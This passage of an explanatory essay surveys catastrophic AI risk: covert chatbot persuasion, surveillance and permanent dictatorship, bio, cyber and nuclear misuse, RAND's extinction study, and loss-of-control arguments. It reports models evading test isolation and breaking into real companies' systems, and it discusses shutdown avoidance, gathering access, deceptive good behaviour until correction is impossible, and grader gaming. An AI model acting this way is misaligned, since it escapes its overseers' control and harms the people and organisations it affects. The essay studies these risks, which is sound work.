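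The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 64th percentile. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, enough to reach about the 51st. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1. The margin of error for the hidden campaign ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect could be zero.

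Velez and colleagues emphasise that chances to persuade people are rare in ordinary use. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached a third of the people it was meant to influence. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but the subject still never came up for 40%.

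But rarity explains less of the tenfold gap than this suggests. An average effect is the product of two numbers:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

The 0.51 is the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side because of the hidden instructions. Reaching everyone would have doubled the average effect to 0.068, only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The rest of the gap arises because the message had little effect on those who received it. The assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also mattered, because the researchers questioned people straight after the open conversation but often weeks after a hidden one. Among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached rose to 0.14. That figure is less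 reliable, since those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The two studies therefore agree that open persuasion works, and they have few disagreements. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long political conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Anthropic's usage figures support this. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

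A company that tried harder to steer its users would risk getting caught. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode quickly became a public embarrassment. Users rated even the restrained assistant that Velez and colleagues built as slightly more biased, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Outsiders can also catch a biased chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers.

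A small effect can still decide a close election. Suppose half of a country's voters use the same chatbot and its owner moves 1% of them from one side to the other. The winning margin changes by one percentage point, and Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point. This calculation favors the manipulator, because the researchers chose basic income as a subject on which few people have firm views. But they changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train the model to be more persuasive, and users' attachment to it might increase the effect. The hidden campaign moved people with more prior trust in the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those with less, though this difference could easily be chance.

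Governments and campaigns can use AI on voters without owning a chatbot, by sending text messages or running fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to hold two-way conversations this way. The main difficulty is still getting people's attention. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year that tried to misuse its models, some of them for political influence, and had seen no evidence that AI had helped them build viral audiences.

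Persuasive AI can also do good. In nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This supports Strain's argument that AI could strengthen democracy by giving every student a private tutor. Bruce Schneier, a security expert much more critical of the industry, also listed teaching among the useful changes in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*. AI's ability to persuade can also spread falsehoods, so its effects depend heavily on who controls it.

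### Who controls the systems

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that when both sides of a political contest use the same few models, the companies that own them gain power over both, because they can decide what the models will and won't argue for. Kissinger and his co-authors had expected something similar. They reasoned in The Wall Street Journal that a few companies and superpowers would control the largest models because training them costs more than $1 billion, though power might spread again as older models became cheaper. That has begun to happen. Velez and colleagues, three academics, built their assistant partly on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone may download. Cheap models weaken the big companies' control, but they also let anyone with modest funds run a hidden campaign.

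*AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, described the whole debate about AI as a contest over power and resources. They doubted that governments needed new ideas to deal with it. They wanted stricter enforcement of existing limits on corporate power, more openness about how companies develop AI, and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones. Public AI would reduce dependence on a few companies, but it would not protect against a government that wanted to misuse it.

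Soros feared governments more than companies. He distinguished open societies, where the state exists to defend the individual's freedom, from closed ones, where individuals exist to serve their rulers. He called AI a mortal threat to open societies because it is particularly good at producing surveillance tools. He also doubted that anyone could enforce global rules on it.

Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack (2023) argued in *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?* that surveillance raises productivity in a narrow sense, because it helps those in charge make people do as they are told, whether they are employers who want faster work or dictators who want obedience. Amazon required its delivery drivers to install an app that scored their driving, and some drivers said it tracked them off duty. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 60% of large employers used digital tools to track workers,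 twice the share before the pandemic. Johnson and colleagues wanted limits on patents for surveillance technology and a right to contest dismissals based on an AI system's judgement. They also wanted trade pressure on China, which was exporting its surveillance tools.

In *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025), Bremmer argued that digital technology, which early internet enthusiasts had expected to disperse power, now helps to centralise it. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), a paper by Oxford researchers, describes city-wide face-recognition networks, software that removes social media posts in real time, and systems that try to predict crimes. It finds that such tools damage liberal norms under many kinds of government, including democracies. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher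 Steven Feldstein doubted that the systems worked as well as people thought, but warned that autocracies were increasingly sharing methods of suppressing discontent.

### The limits of surveillance

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make the strongest case that AI will not produce a perfect police state. Their argument begins with how rare real threats to a regime are. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a threat, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 real threats. It also flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat. If officials raise the threshold for flagging people, they arrest fewer innocents but miss more opponents.

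Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better software won't remove this choice, because people adapt. They wear masks, invent code words and move to private chats, so a model trained on last month's behaviour is soon out of date. Officials also distort the data, reporting calm when their superiors want stability and threats when they want vigilance. Repression therefore taints autocracies' own data, which partly answers an argument Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts made in Journal of Democracy's *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023). They argued that autocracies have a data advantage because they can collect useful data from democracies, while AI in democracies absorbs material that repression has tainted.

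China's experience during the pandemic shows how such control can backfire. A health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine them to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. The government abruptly dropped most of the restrictions in December, but it also detained some of the protesters.

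Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, after Russia had stopped recognising the court.

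Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That is true if perfect means free of errors, but a regime can tolerate errors. In the example above, the first check shrinks the search from a million people to about 10,000. A second check, also 99% accurate and with unrelated errors, would leave about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people, and a cruel enough government might be willing to arrest them all. Real errors are rarely so independent, and human analysts would struggle to check 10,000 people closely. But a language model could read all their messages, so the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect at this stage may not last.

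Their argument about bluffing is more convincing. People censor themselves because someone might be watching, so a regime benefits from a reputation for seeing everything, and every visible failure damages that reputation.

### Which harms people can undo

Societies could slowly reverse much of the damage described so far. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company can make friends, and schools can teach critical thinking again. Opinions that a chatbot changes mostly drift back within months. Trust in genuine recordings could take longer to restore, but people learned to live with forged documents and retouched photographs.

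Concentrated power is hard to take back because those who hold it can block attempts to remove them. Voters can remove a party that won an election with the help of manipulative software, but not if it cancels the next election. A brief deception can therefore have permanent results. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that without proper moral foundations, machines used in governance could "trap us forever", but they did not explain how this would happen.

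People who argue that AI could make a dictatorship permanent usually start with how past dictatorships ended. Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections within two years. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The argument is that AI could make each of these endings less likely.

A ruler has to keep enough soldiers and police loyal because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, which autonomous weapons would not do. In 2026, cameras were not enough to save Iran's government, which needed men who were willing to shoot, some of them from foreign militias. A regime that fully automated its weapons and police work would need far fewer willing people.

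Plots by insiders would also become riskier. False alarms make it hard to find dissidents among millions, but they are much less of a problem for a ruler who watches only the elite. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 most important officers and officials are plotting. A system with the same 99% accuracy catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags about 50 others, so about half of its suspects are guilty. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already knows whom it wants to watch.

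The ruler's death might not end the regime either. Successors usually have aims of their own, but AI systems trained to pursue the founder's aims could keep enforcing them, and people can copy software indefinitely. This would require successful alignment, because the systems would have to reliably do what their owner intended. Technical progress that makes AI less likely to escape human control could therefore make a lasting dictatorship easier.

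That leaves foreign rivals, the main reason to doubt the argument. Even a stable dictatorship in one country would not be an existential catastrophe while other countries remained free and could eventually outcompete it or help its people. The regime would have to rule the world, or divide it with a few similar regimes. Schneier and Sanders thought in 2023 that no country would win a monopoly on AI, because research is so international. That is less certain if a small lead can grow quickly once AI systems do most of the research.

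If all this happened, it would be the unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. A lasting dictatorship is the political outcome that people most often call existential, because other social harms usually leave people able to notice the damage and change course. It also requires much more than today's cameras and chatbots, since no government can yet do without human soldiers, police and officials, some of whom can still refuse orders.

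## How misuse or war could cause mass deaths, and whether humanity would survive

A lasting dictatorship could ruin humanity's prospects without killing many people, while terrorists or generals could kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors who are free to rebuild.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories by their source. Malicious use is when people deliberately harm others with AI. An AI race is competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, even though everyone ends up worse off. Organisational risks are accidents, such as when a developer leaks a dangerous model or fails to stop thieves from copying it. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control and pursue their own aims.

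Anthropic disclosed an organisational failure in August 2026. Its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, but the case shows that a company can have a safeguard without using it. The four sources of risk can also combine. For example, a company racing a rival might neglect security and let thieves steal a model, which could then help a terrorist carry out an attack.

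This scheme classifies disasters by cause, not by size. How many people die depends mostly on the weapon.

### Engineered disease

In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Although the cult had money and trained scientists, its attempts to make biological weapons killed nobody. The worry is that AI could supply the skill that such groups lack.

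Disease is more dangerous than gas because it spreads by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of omicron, a variant of Covid-19, which about one American in four and every second European had caught within 100 days of its discovery. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to the number of people able to start one:

attacks per year = people able to attack × share who try each year × share of attempts that succeed

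By one estimate, 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. Suppose that one in a million of them tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds. The world could then expect a successful attack about every 330 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to three million, it could expect one about every three years. Apart from the 30,000, these numbers are assumptions that could easily be wrong in either direction. Newcomers would probably fail more often than trained biologists, but they might be more willing to try, since biologists have careers to lose.

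The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Troubleshooting requires know-how that people usually acquire through laboratory work, and many experts had expected the lack of it to keep amateurs from making biological weapons.

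But a model that answers questions well may not be much help in making a weapon. Uplift studies provide better evidence by comparing how people perform with an AI model and with only the internet. Early ones found little or no benefit, though they were small and used models that are now obsolete. A later one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially. Researchers have to use harmless stand-in tasks because testing people on real weapons tasks could break the law. Some experts still think most novices would fail to get the equipment and regulated materials or to carry out the complex procedures.

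Developers have become more worried about their own products. In 2025 several released models with extra filters because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further, reporting in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. That limit affects how bad an attack could be, because doctors have vaccines or treatments for several known agents but would have to start almost from nothing against a new one.

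Filters only protect models that companies run themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23% of the best specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one leading tool in seven was both risky and free to download. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models works, but that people may be able to undo it with further training. Disease surveillance and faster vaccine development work whatever software an attacker used.

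### Attacks on infrastructure

Cyberattacks kill indirectly, so attackers would have to shut down power, water or hospitals for long enough that people died of cold, thirst or untreated illness. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by working switches by hand. A winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, many for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. To kill millions, an attack would probably have to black out a large region for weeks or months.

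AI makes attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work in a computer intrusion, with humans making only the critical decisions. Three months later, however, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably complete long attacks, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory.

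The first half of that assessment was out of date within the year. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also defeated a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs power stations and factories, in 3 of 10 attempts.

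AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1 it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while an older model failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer.

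The test on this network differed from an attack on a real one in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that no security staff were watching, that the network was small and unusually simple, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the models might have been more effective with a bigger budget or a human helper.

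The lack of defenders may matter less than it seems. When American government testers broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, only one noticed and contained them, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but neither model solved any in the top category.

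The number of capable attackers is likely to grow, because anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if that lag holds, people will be able to download a comparable model between about March and June 2027. AISI warned that the lag may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber task frontier models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year.

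Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, although a power company may need months to install a fix. AI could easily contribute to a cyberattack that meets California's threshold of $1 billion in damage, since the NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion in 2017 without AI. Nobody has shown that AI could cut off power to much of the world for months, which is closer to what it would take to kill hundreds of millions of people.

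### Nuclear escalation

Nuclear weapons could already cause mass deaths. In a 2022 simulation published in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sun. Other scientists dispute how much smoke such a war would produce. AI adds little to the weapons' explosive power, but it could affect who decides to use them and how fast.

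*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, considers three ways this could happen. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises them. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. AI might deceive leaders, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data that look like an attack. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks, if safeguards were weak.

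The main obstacle is that people still have to authorise a launch, and some have refused. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that American warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. Ordinarily, the captain and the political officer both had to consent before the submarine could launch its nuclear torpedo. Both did, so a machine applying that rule would have fired. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it.

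Machines have some advantages, since a computer would not have been angry or half-conscious from the heat. But a country that fears a faster enemy has a reason to remove the pauses that let someone like Arkhipov object. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that automated forces could turn an accident into a war before humans could step in, and that leaders might risk human extinction to avoid defeat. Both sides could automate even if they prefer slower decisions, because each expects the other to do so.

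### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

A war that killed five billion people would leave about three billion alive. A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove little about methods they had not considered.

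They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit such a scattered population or to contaminate all farmland. Even fires in the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer pointed out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. That figure assumes that everybody catches it. In general:

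survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of infected who die)

For a population of 8.2 billion, this gives:

| Share infected | Survivors if it kills half of those infected | If it kills 99% | If it kills 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 billion | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 95% | 4.3 billion | 490 million | 410 million |
| 99.9% | 4.1 billion | 90 million | 9 million |
| 100% | 4.1 billion | 82 million | 820,000 |

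If one person in twenty escapes infection, about 400 million people survive, however deadly the disease is. People would also try to avoid infection. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. RAND's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, and that AI could help to spread them worldwide. To cause extinction, the attacker would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely to happen this way, but could not rule it out.

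A climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer, and releasing a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND's team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

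Such an industry would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a single banned gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. RAND's scenario requires more than 10,000 times that amount in total, so governments would probably have years to find the factories and stop them.

### Why killing everyone is harder

RAND concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause one, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

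Misuse and war are more likely to end in mass death than in extinction, mainly because extinction would require killing the survivors too. A terrorist needs to succeed only once to cause a pandemic, and a war can continue through retaliation without anybody wanting the final result. But killing the last few million people, on islands and in mountains and bunkers, would take years of deliberate effort. Human attackers would be dying too, or losing the ships, fuel and communications they needed to continue. Generals also usually want their own side to win and survive. AI changes this only if it can replace the people needed to hunt down the survivors.

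The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI system could take power without first killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once in control, the system could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to assume that a superintelligence would use only three methods known to humans.

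A reader replied below the article that the Observatory had not offered a concrete alternative. That is fair, though it is an odd demand of people who argue that a superintelligence would think of something they cannot. The point about control is stronger, and RAND's calculations do not address it, but it concerns AI systems that take power for themselves. RAND's reasoning is much more convincing for misuse and war, because a terrorist with a chatbot cannot make a country surrender and then spend a century eliminating it.

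Vermeer rejected a shutdown of AI development, arguing that stopping makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. But someone can care a great deal about them and still think that the risk of hundreds of millions of deaths, or a small chance of extinction, is too great, so it does not follow that development can simply continue. His other recommendations are easier to accept, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases would reduce the danger whether or not AI was involved.

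### Whether survivors could recover

RAND's researchers warned that even if a catastrophe left enough people to continue the species, the small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe and could still go extinct. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. If people survived but never rebuilt civilisation, that would still be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which includes unrecoverable collapse.

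Some evidence suggests that humanity could survive mass deaths. Vermeer thought that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, who probably numbered several thousand, survived for about 10,000 years after rising seas cut them off from the rest of humanity. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, yet governments, universities and trade survived it. But no civilisation has lost 99% of its people and then rebuilt, so there is little historical evidence about the worst cases.

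If 820,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would need about 930 years to return to 8.2 billion. At 0.1% a year, which is faster than humanity grew during most of its history before industry, they would need about 9,200 years. They could rebuild before reaching that number, since the industrial revolution began with fewer than a billion people, but the longer the population stayed small, the more likely it is that a drought, epidemic or volcanic eruption would wipe it out.

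Survivors would also start with things that early farmers lacked, including productive crops, libraries and huge amounts of refined metal. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that they would probably recover, but he worried that people are burning the easy-to-reach coal that a second industrial revolution might need. Survivors could use charcoal and water power instead, though nobody knows whether those would be enough.

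Even a modest chance of permanent collapse makes a large difference under Parfit's weighting. Suppose a war kills 99% of humanity and the survivors have a one-in-ten chance of never recovering. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the war is nearly as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction, even though it would count under RAND's method as a disaster that humanity survived.

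## How control over AI could be lost for good

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in a way people can no longer correct. Survivors of a war or a pandemic could rebuild, because the danger would not be planning against them. Losing control of AI would be different, according to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong goal might work to defeat every attempt to stop it. If the loss of control were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

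The fear of losing control to machines is much older than ChatGPT. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) recalls that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

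### From a mistaken goal to a takeover

The modern argument comes mainly from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). It starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Russell's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. AI developers face the same problem when they choose what to reward in training. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure of what people care about stops being one when somebody optimises for it. He compares AI systems to companies that find loopholes in the law, and powerful companies are better at this than weak ones.

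As Hinton warned, the same intermediate aims are useful for very different goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. One such aim is staying in operation. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but a 20% chance of being shut down first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise this to 90%, whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips. Other such aims include gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's goals unchanged.

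The calculation applies only to a system that pursues its task and gives no weight to what people would think of its methods. Russell's remedy is to make machines unsure of what people want. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a machine's owner, acting immediately has an expected value of zero. Waiting for the owner, who allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that its own judgment is right, or if the owner often chooses badly. Nobody has yet shown how to train a large language model to reason this way reliably.

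The next part of the argument concerns how fast AI could improve. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine able to design better machines could start an "intelligence explosion". Whether one happens depends on how long each improvement takes. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of improvements will fit within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). If each instead takes 10% longer than the one before because the easy ideas run out, the tenth takes 28 months and there is no explosion. Even if the times did halve at first, shortages of chips and electricity would eventually stop the halving. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 thought that automated AI research might be close, but nobody knows which of these patterns it would follow.

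Finally, people would notice that the system was not doing what they meant, and would try to correct it. Bengio says they might fail because the system's abilities could grow too fast or without anyone noticing, because software is easy to copy to other machines, or because people who depended on its services might oppose switching it off. A system that expected correction would also have a reason to behave well until correction was impossible. It could harm people without hating them, just as people, Russell points out, are driving gorillas towards extinction without having that as a goal.

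### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke a version of this argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could do with more power. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true.

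| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
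| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The answer, about 5%, is sensitive to small disagreements about the figures. Adding ten percentage points to every figure except the last, and five to the last, gives 13%, while subtracting ten from each gives 1.6%. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

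The first two claims have largely come true since then. AI is now more persuasive than elite debaters in text, and companies compete to sell systems that plan and act by themselves. If both claims are certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. This estimate is rough because the events that settled the first two may also be evidence about the rest.

Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about AI, called the 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* A common objection to the method is that people asked about one step at a time tend to leave some doubt at each, and these doubts compound. Six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which would often make the later ones more likely.

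Soares also thought it might be more natural to ask what has to go right. The forecaster Eli Lifland argued similarly in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing may push everyone towards low estimates. For example, humanity might be safe only if researchers solve alignment, every leading developer uses the solution, and governments stop everyone else from building unsafe systems. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives a 51% chance of safety, so the same method now produces a high estimate of disaster, 49%.

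Carlsmith replied that people who refuse to divide a claim into parts can overlook how many things have to be true. He was right that multiplying the probabilities is valid when each is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. But his six claims describe only one route to disaster, so even a perfect estimate of their combined probability would understate the total existential risk from AI.

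Bengio allows for a second route in a formula he offered to experts:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the probability that a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI within ten years. B is the probability that someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal. C is the probability that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences protect people anyway. If A, B and C are each 50% and D is 80%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 7.5%, where 0.75 is the chance of deliberate misuse, misalignment or both. Without deliberate misuse, the risk would be 5%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is doubtful because careless access rules would make both more likely.

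### What language models lacked in 2024

Because probabilities for events decades away are hard to check, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) compares existing models with seven characteristics that earlier writers, mainly Bostrom, thought a takeover might require. The first six would make a system able to take over, and the seventh, dangerous goals, would lead it to do so with catastrophic results. Baum warns that the list may be incomplete and that some items may be unnecessary.

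| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Only in narrow areas such as coding exercises | Many AI company employees think automated AI research may be close |
| Strategy | Poor even at basic planning | Models carry out long attacks on simulated company networks |
| Manipulating people | Some ability to deceive | AI persuades better than elite debaters, by text |
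| Hacking | A tool for human operators | Models have broken into real systems without being told to |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | AI solves famous open problems in mathematics |
| Economic productivity | Promising, with uncertain business models | Many people use AI, but most firms use it lightly |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Some models act on what they expect a grader to reward |

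The biggest gap was in strategy. Researchers had asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum concluded that the models of the day had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He expected future models to be fairly safe too, because deep learning, the method behind them, seemed to have fundamental limits. He also cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text to train on by 2026.

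That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but AI's gaps in strategy and hacking have since narrowed sharply. Training on AI-written answers has also eased the shortage of text. Baum had advised governments to watch for these changes and, if they appeared, to consider tougher measures, up to a halt in research. By that test, the case for such measures is much stronger than in 2024.

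None of this shows that a model could take over now. According to Veiga, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Five months later, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

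### The incidents of July 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got around the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests, and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The models were mostly trying to pass difficult tests, some of which may have had no solution.

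Some copies also set their own tasks aside and collected access that might be useful to other copies. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, but these copies were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of planning to rule anyone. Other copies refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its released products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal set-up, the tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

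Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six of them, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left a connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete their exercises.

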